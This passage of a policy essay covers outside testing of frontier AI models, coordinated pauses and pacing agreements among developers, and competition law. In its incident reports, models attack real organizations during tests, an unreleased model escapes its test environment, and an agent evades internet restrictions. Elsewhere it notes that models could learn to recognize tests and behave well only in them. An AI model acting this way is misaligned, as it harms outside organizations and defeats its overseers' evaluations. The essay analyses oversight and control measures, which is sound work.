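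CAISI has become less open. By November it had stopped publishing its research and had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope it will bring the center more influence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

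UK AISI is better funded but also needs developers' consent to test their models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. This was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organization outside the US access to the model.

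Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, so developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treats the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

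The episode shows that a third party can close a channel between two others just by asking. It also shows that the public could lose findings like the worrying result UK AISI published in late September, after testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

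| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary arrangements with developers |
| Timing | Before release and afterwards | Usually before release |
| Publication | Stopped in 2026 | Some results, sometimes weeks after release |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 |

A bill in Congress would remove American developers' right to refuse the government access to their models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the most powerful models before deployment, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its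 recommendations before deploying a model.

If the government didn't finish its review in time, the developer could deploy anyway. This protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed one would let models through unexamined, which is a real possibility given the state of CAISI. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can't replace a government review because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

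### Researchers and safe harbours

Academic researchers can usually test a model without an invitation by opening an ordinary customer account. But the filters stay on, and the company can close the account at any time. Terms meant to prevent abuse often forbid what a tester needs to do, such as getting around a safeguard. The company's monitoring staff may be unable to tell a researcher who succeeds from an attacker.

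The usual proposal is a safe harbour, which protects specified conduct if the person meets stated conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. It also called for protection against account suspensions, with independent review of decisions to exclude a researcher. This second protection may matter more in practice, because closing an account takes a minute and can end a project, whereas a lawsuit is expensive and looks bad for the developer.

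American law provides only part of this. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't restrict what companies do, and it concerns security flaws, which may not include a chatbot giving medical advice that could kill a patient. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned largely that researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own services, which an exemption wouldn't have changed.

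Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, but that procedure can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days unless publishing them would materially increase the danger. These commitments don't cover unreleased models or apply to companies that haven't signed the code. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

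Developers have reason to worry that attackers would pose as researchers. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts a month for dangerous biology, and 20 belong to genuine researchers. Tolerating all such behaviour would also protect the other 980. If researchers register in advance with a university or another trusted body, the company can exempt their accounts and investigate the rest.

If testers register their accounts, the company could treat those accounts differently. A few testers could therefore use ordinary-looking accounts, like restaurant inspectors who arrive unannounced, with only the outside body knowing who they are. The company would learn that an account belonged to a tester when it tried to suspend it, so it would have to be willing to accept occasional embarrassment.

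In November 2026, New York launched a state-funded program at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems independently. More than 80 scientists will do the testing, using computers from a $500 million public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly. Public funding makes them less dependent on the industry, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models or versions without filters.

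### When several developers share one tester

Tests can also hurt people who have nothing to do with them. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI publicly said its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. The earliest of those tests took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by mid-September. Models from Meta and Google also reached real companies during tests in 2026. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for their developers, was involved in several of these cases.

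If Anthropic had recognized a breach in April and warned the other developers, OpenAI would have had up to three months before the July attack to check whether its own tests were properly isolated, and Meta and Google could have checked theirs. The warning would have revealed little about Claude, because the fault was in how people had set up the tests.

It might not have been enough, however. OpenAI resumed testing in July despite its own earlier warning signs, and a company can more easily ignore a message about a competitor's mistake than an alert on its own systems.

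A faulty test environment can do more harm when several developers share the contractor that runs it. Suppose a contractor uses the same faulty environment for four developers, running five tests a month for each, and each test has a 5% chance that the model reaches a real system. One developer discovers the fault and stops testing. If a confidentiality clause keeps the contractor from telling the other three, they run 15 more tests the next month, with a 54% chance of at least one further incident.

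The same contractor is best placed to send the warning because it knows who else uses the environment. Its contracts should require it to tell every client about a fault in its own methods within a day or so, without naming the client that found it. They should also specify who must notify an outside organization when a model has entered its systems. Otherwise the developer and the contractor may each assume the other has done it.

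Using several contractors would limit the damage from any one contractor's mistake and give developers an alternative when they lose confidence in one. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations while it improved its precautions. That was sensible, but it left outsiders unable to test for a dangerous ability just after several models had demonstrated it.

### Choices for a designer

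The most important choice is which version of a model to hand over. Testing public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, keeps product plans secret, but the results arrive after customers already have access. Testing an earlier version can give results before release, but the developer may then change the model and release something that nobody outside has examined. A reasonable compromise is to test a nearly finished version thoroughly and repeat a small random sample of the tests on the released version. The agreement also has to cover powerful models that a company uses only internally. An agreement whose requirements began at release would not have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

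Who writes the tests also matters. A developer's own tests share its blind spots, while a rival's tests may suit the rival's models better, as both companies found in 2025. A common standard makes results comparable but encourages companies to train for it. OpenAI wants more standardization and thinks bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI could help provide it. These bodies could run a common core of tests on every model and let each tester add tasks that no developer has seen. For the common core, each developer should be able to correct the technical set-up for its own model, so that a formatting error doesn't count as a safety failure.

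If the developer sees the test results first, it can repair flaws and correct the tester's mistakes, but it can also press for softer wording or release the model before anyone else knows the results. If a government sees them first, the developer may become reluctant to take part. A security agency such as the NSA may also prefer to keep a serious flaw secret for its own use. For ordinary findings, the developer could have two weeks alone with the draft. If a finding suggests immediate danger, the tester should tell the developer and a civilian authority on the same day.

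A developer that can veto publication is tempted to publish only its successes. A rival with complete freedom to publish could release an unflattering result in the week of a competitor's launch, a risk the two companies in the 2025 exercise reduced by publishing together. A government institute can stop publishing, as CAISI has. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for publishing a summary, whatever it contains, and let the developer remove only details that would help an attacker. If the parties miss the deadline, the tester should be free to publish alone.

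A developer will also worry that a rival could use a test to study its product. The tester sees what the model can do and how it fails, and it collects thousands of answers that could serve as training data. The agreement can ban training on those answers, set a date for deleting them and keep the testers apart from staff who build products. Such rules are as hard to enforce here as they are for shared warnings, but restricting access further could weaken the test, since a tester that can't read the model's reasoning may miss deliberate deception. For the most sensitive material, an embedded evaluator could run the rival's tests on the developer's own machines and send back only the scores. The rival would learn much less about the model, but it would have to trust the evaluator to notice anything strange in the transcripts.

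## Agreeing to pause or slow development together

If an outside tester finds that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can stop work on it, but a rival may be only weeks away from building a model with the same ability. In a coordinated pause, several developers agree to stop a defined activity when a defined danger sign appears. In a pacing agreement, they keep working but go more slowly than they would if they were simply competing.

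### From a failed test to a restart

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. **Testing.** Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. **Individual pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already on the market, and holds back related research papers.
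3. **Coordinated pause.** The other developers learn of the failure, from the company, an auditor or a public announcement, and stop the same activities on similar models of their own.
4. **Investigation.** The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. **Restart.** Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

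A particular test result triggers the pause, whereas the signatories of an open letter in March 2023 wanted a halt of at least six months regardless of any result. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Agreeing on the details is much harder. Alaga and Schuett leave it to others to define a failed test, a similar model and an adequate level of safety. The definition of "similar" could determine whether the scheme has any effect. Hardly any rival would have to stop if it meant the same design and training data, whereas all the leading companies might have to if it meant a comparable amount of computing power.

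The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | Who tests | Who alerts the others | Who enforces the pause | Who permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Whoever publishes the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through penalties in the contract | The developers together |
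| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required by law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett would accept the voluntary version only as a stopgap. The second version is a binding contract, but a company can break it and pay the penalty. If a three-month lead is worth $3 billion and the penalty is $1 billion, the company profits by breaking the contract, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that the law should eventually require pauses.

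A shared auditor with access to every company could also give each of them much of the confidence in the others that an assurance game requires. But one badly designed test could then stop the whole industry or let a dangerous model through. Using several auditors reduces that risk, but a company that has fallen behind might want its auditor to trigger a pause so that it can catch up.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

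Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, 267 of them anonymously, and the total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories wanted the option to slow down rather than an immediate pause, and argued that no single company or country could slow AI development on its own. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) sees some merit in this objection.

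In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study how current models go wrong.

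The first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, would make it possible to check the other two, which are an agreement among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments. As a precedent, he cites the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. He acknowledged that parts of the agreement among companies were legally difficult and would need government support. Felstead had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

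Other AI leaders welcomed Amodei's proposal but gave few specifics. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, and that pacing had been a major subject inside the company for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's fears, since companies use unreleased models to build new ones, and an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

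Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected a slowdown outright, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, so his administration has accepted something like Amodei's first step. But his refusal to support a slowdown leaves the second step without the government support that Amodei said it needed.

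Some critics doubt that the companies should decide how fast AI is developed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in rules that keep every company in its current position. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

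By 30 November the two leading companies had published competing plans. Amodei asked for a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

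### The companies that slowed down alone

In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the prevailing view that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Within a few months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed down, at least partly. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding successful behavior, and pretraining means the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

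| Company and start (2026) | What stopped | Trigger | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release; its largest planned training run | An unreleased model's escape from its test environment | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Its models' intrusions into real organizations during tests | Several weeks for the training | Anthropic's decision |
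| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's evasion of internet restrictions; intrusions into government websites | Unclear | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; a wish to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

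Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work during its August pause. OpenAI cited its September pause in its November essay as proof of its seriousness, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* found it unclear whether that pause was still in force.

As part of its November measures, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

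Taken literally, then, the claim that no company can slow down alone is false. But most of these pauses are weak evidence against it, because they followed security failures, when continuing would also have been risky for the company. The November delay is a better counterexample. Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, and they rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

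The same post asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay happened, since nobody outside saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus can be very expensive. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how long the delay is, and the company kept selling new products in the meantime, releasing two models on 9 November.

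Neither company has published a figure for how much its restraint set it back. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI refers to "a real competitive cost" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. A company that is three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week delay and the rest in a second one. A company can therefore slow down alone and stay in front only for as long as its lead lasts. After that it would have to accept second place, which it might well survive, but no leading developer has yet chosen to do this.

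Frontier development also continued. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Gan's finding that one careful lab achieves far less than a common rule also supports the signatories' argument, which is more convincing as a claim about the industry's pace than as an excuse for any one company.

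### A pause clause with numbers

Suppose five developers share an auditor and want to guard against agents that escape from tests. The clause and its numbers are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | In a sealed imitation of the internet, the model leaves its permitted area in at least 3 of 100 runs |
| Activity stopped | Within 24 hours, the developer stops training the model with tools and stops using it for research on future models. The other four do the same with any model that took at least half as much computing power to train, until that model passes the restart test |
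| Proof of stopping | The auditor reads the job records of each company's data centers and compares them with electricity use. A company with 100,000 chips must account for at least 99,000 every day |
| Condition for restart | No escapes in 300 new runs that the developer hasn't seen. The auditor decides within ten days and publishes the number of attempts |

A model that escapes in 1% of runs on average has an 8% chance of triggering the pause and a 5% chance of passing the restart test. A model that averages 3% would trigger the pause only 58% of the time, so the auditor should repeat the first test. A lower trigger would catch more dangerous models, but it would also stop work more often by chance, and companies that had paused unnecessarily might leave the agreement.

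Each company restarts separately because Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. Under this clause, a leader that failed the test on purpose would delay its rivals only until their own models passed.

The records are the weakest part. They can show that a particular job stopped, but a company may be able to label forbidden training as something else, and comparing the records with electricity use won't always reveal the mislabeling. The auditor would need to inspect what a random sample of jobs does.

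### Keeping the letter of a pause and defeating its purpose

The easiest way to cheat the clause is to keep retaking the test. If a company submits ten slightly different versions of a model that still escapes in 1% of runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The auditor therefore publishes the number of attempts, and it should require a longer test after each failure. A company can also train its models to recognize the test and behave well in it. For this reason, Alaga and Schuett recommend private test material. They also recommend checking that the model on sale is the one that passed.

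During a pause, a company's researchers could develop better training methods on small models, then apply them all at once to a big one when the pause ends, producing a larger jump in capabilities than steady work would have. Safety research can have the same effect, since some techniques that make a model better behaved also make it more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the computing power for such work and capping how much it may improve capabilities.

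The effect of Anthropic's 14-day rule depends heavily on its wording. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the rule as starting the wait after the company has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Read literally, this lets the company use an unfinished version for research while training continues. Alignment and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work. The company could also spend the 14 days on tests it would have run anyway. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, and these gaps don't mean it intends to exploit them, but a less scrupulous company could adopt the same wording and change almost nothing in practice.

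Häggström himself objects that the wait is far too short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of full recursive self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two he hopes for. Even that overstates the delay, because the company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

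OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, has a different gap. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much more capable through reasoning. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations, which would have to cover this gap.

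Some companies may treat the rules as paperwork. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy. He doubts anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

### Developers outside the agreement

A pause among five companies would not stop a sixth from continuing. The usual worry is that Chinese developers would catch up, and in 2023 Alaga and Schuett gave three reasons to think this worry overblown. They argued that pauses would be too short for Chinese developers to catch up meaningfully, that American export controls limited those developers' supply of advanced chips, and that fear of the Communist Party gave them less incentive to build frontier language models. The third reason is much weaker now. In his November essay, Amodei described American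 developers as rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

His estimate creates a problem for his plan. If American companies are eight months ahead and want to keep a three-month lead, they can slow down by only five months in total while Chinese companies continue at full speed. That is well short of a year or two. To gain more time, they would have to slow the Chinese developers too, or persuade them to slow down voluntarily.

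Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in staying ahead. Chinese developers may also slow down somewhat when American ones do, to the extent that they learn by distilling American models. But Beijing has little reason to trust a partner that asks for restraint while restricting its access to chips. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each government could reasonably suspect the other of wanting an agreement that halts development at a moment that suits its own side.

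Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei believes, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Such a pause would remove the objection about China, and Amodei's only remaining reasons to oppose it would be his beliefs that AI's benefits are too great to forgo and that companies can build it safely.

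An agreement between countries would need proof that both had stopped. The closest precedent is probably the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But missiles are large and easy to count. Satellite images can show a big data center and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to examine job records or equipment on the chips, and each government would fear that the inspectors were also stealing secrets.

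Hiding a project would also become easier over time. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The site would draw 140 megawatts, which is difficult to conceal. If better methods halve the number of chips needed each year, then after three years the same run would take 12,500 chips and about 18 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centers. So an agreement would have to track chips from the factory onwards and lower its limits regularly. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September does neither, but officials who have handled a few accidents together might find it easier to discuss inspections.

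Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, can join a pause on training but can't take back what they have already released. Alaga and Schuett therefore propose that participants keep frontier models behind a controlled service and leave less capable models open. A milder rule would let a company publish a model's weights once the model had passed the restart test, with a wider safety margin because the decision is permanent. Many people in the industry would resist even this. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that several of the same companies had publicly championed openness only days before the employees' letter.

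Companies that could join but refuse are the easiest outsiders to influence, because they usually operate under the same governments and buy from the same suppliers. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms and cut off computing power to developers that ignore one. This would have little effect on a developer with its own data centers, such as Google, Meta or xAI. Developers could also copy treaties that take effect only once enough parties have signed. Each could then commit without the risk of being the only one to stop, but any company whose signature the others required would have a veto. If Meta or xAI refused to sign, the remaining companies could pause without them, accept losing part of their lead, and ask for a law that binds everyone.

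## Keeping cooperation within competition law

The five developers in the hypothetical pause clause would promise each other to stop improving their products for a while. Each might sign because it fears an accident, but competition law presumes that customers are harmed when rivals agree not to compete. The law is much less strict about a warning that helps a rival repair a flaw.

### Agreement and restraint

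Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff mainly has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

An agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act can be informal, and courts often infer one from circumstances, but similar conduct alone isn't enough. When OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in August 2026, they didn't violate section 1 if each decided independently, even if each knew what the other was doing. The pauses could have been illegal if one company had offered to stop on condition that the other did, and the other had accepted.

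An offer to coordinate can create legal risk even when it is made in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for using a call with stock analysts to signal the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC relied on a separate law that lets it act against an invitation to collude, even without an agreement. Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so was not about prices, but a hostile lawyer could describe it in similar terms.

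Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable. One is to condemn certain agreements outright, or "per se", because they almost always harm customers. Fixing prices, dividing up customers and jointly limiting output are the standard examples, and executives who take part can go to prison for up to ten years. Showing that the price was fair is not a defense.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. Defendants usually win. Michael Carrier, a law professor, studied rule-of-reason cases from 1999 to 2009 and found that courts decided 97% of them at the first step.

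Safety is difficult to use as a defense because an agreement's benefits have to be benefits to competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected any defense that assumes "competition itself is unreasonable". AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. A stronger argument would be that customers want safe models and the agreement helps supply them, which is easier to argue for a common safety test than for a slowdown.

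The closest American precedent for an agreement to slow a technology is from 1969, when the Justice Department sued the main US carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled that year. The alleged delay made the public less safe, whereas a pause in AI development is meant to make it safer, but the case shows that enforcers think companies should compete on how fast they innovate.

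### The European rule

The EU equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination in which companies stop deciding independently. Its list of examples includes limiting "technical development", so a pacing agreement comes very close to the wording of the ban. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it had that effect. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

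Article 101 also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. An agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave real competition in the market. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and bear the consequences if they are wrong.

Two decisions show how far this exemption might extend. In 1999 the Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing and importing the least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. But in 2021 it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, paid no fine.

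The carmakers had agreed on the size of their tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid, which limited how well their cars could perform. The Commission told them they could standardize the tanks' filler necks. Agreeing on a common format for AI safety tests is like standardizing the filler necks, while agreeing on a common capability limit is like fixing the tank size. Safety could still justify a limit on AI that would not be justified for exhaust systems, but the companies would have to prove that they needed it.

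### Five acts, from safest to riskiest

No court has ruled on any of these acts by AI developers, so the ranking is a judgment based on how courts and enforcers have treated other industries.

| Act | Legal risk | Why | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a jailbreak | Low | The recipient's product gets better, and the sender reveals no prices or plans | Adding news of unreleased products raises it |
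| Publishing joint test standards | Low to moderate | Standards help customers compare products, but members can use them against outsiders | Open membership and voluntary use lower it |
| Exchanging release dates | High | Each company learns how long it can wait without losing customers | Giving the dates only to a government lowers it |
| Agreeing a common pause trigger | High | Each company promises to stop competing in a defined situation | Leaving each company free to decide what to do lowers it |
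| Agreeing a slower pace | Very high | The agreement directly limits what customers get, and when | Only an exemption or a public order is likely to help much |

In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies weren't considering biology jailbreaks, but their reasoning also applies to warnings about them, since such information is technical and reveals little about prices or business plans.

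Test standards carry more legal risk than they seem to. In the 1970s, people connected to a maker of boiler safety devices used their positions in an engineering society to obtain an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. An AI testing body would face the same risk if staff from the leading developers wrote a test that a smaller company's model failed for irrelevant reasons.

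Release dates are a hard case because sharing them can improve safety but harm customers. Suppose company A plans to launch in March with its safety tests unfinished, because it thinks company B may launch in February. If B tells A that it will launch in June, A can spend three more months on testing. But A's customers also wait three more months, and A no longer needs to worry about losing them to B. A court would probably focus on the harm to customers. B could reduce the pressure on A with less legal risk by publishing the tests it intends to pass before any launch, without giving a date.

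A pause trigger can also take a legally safer form, in which the companies publish a common definition of a failed test and each decides separately what to do after a failure. This is closer to a standard, but it gives each company much less assurance about what the others will do. Using a shared auditor doesn't remove the antitrust risk. Since a 1939 case about cinemas, courts have been able to treat rivals as one conspiracy when each goes along with a third party's plan knowing that the others have received the same proposal.

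### Existing routes and their gaps

Private lawsuits are a large part of the risk, because a successful plaintiff receives three times the actual loss. Suppose slower progress makes a $20 subscription worth $1 less per month to 20 million subscribers for a year. They lose $240 million, and the court awards $720 million. Any one of the cooperating companies could have to pay the whole amount.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and later extended, reduces this danger for joint research. Courts must judge a joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, their liability is limited to the actual loss, $240 million in the example. Five developers could use the law to set up a laboratory that designs escape tests. But its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict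 the members' other research, unless the restriction protects the venture's own secrets. The five developers therefore could not use it to limit their training runs. The law also protects organizations that develop standards, but not the companies taking part.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department issued a favorable letter in 2014 for a platform for sharing cyber threats. During the pandemic in 2020, it promised answers on health projects within a week. A letter would suit AI developers planning a testing standard or a new warning channel.

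The Justice Department's business review procedure is much less useful for a pause. The department's letter doesn't bind the FTC, state attorneys general or customers who sue, and the department can change its mind. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so companies can't use it to get approval for talks they have already begun. They also need the department to be sympathetic to the plan.

The Defense Production Act provides the strongest existing protection against antitrust claims. Under section 708, the president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defense, which by law includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that stay within the agreement have a legal defense against such claims. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would work, and officials supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management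 Agency used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

Congress wrote section 708 to help companies produce what the country needs, so using it to hold back a product would be unusual, though it might be possible if the product threatened power stations. The larger obstacle is that the government has to start the process, and President Trump, who has rejected a slowdown, is unlikely to invite companies to arrange one.

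### The exemption before Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a new exemption on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect two kinds of cooperation, provided they concern one of six risks:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that threatens national security
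- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- weak protection against unauthorized access that could lead to one of these outcomes or benefit those countries

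The first protected kind of cooperation is exchanging information or assistance, including software and staff. The second goes much further and would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. They would first have to give the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

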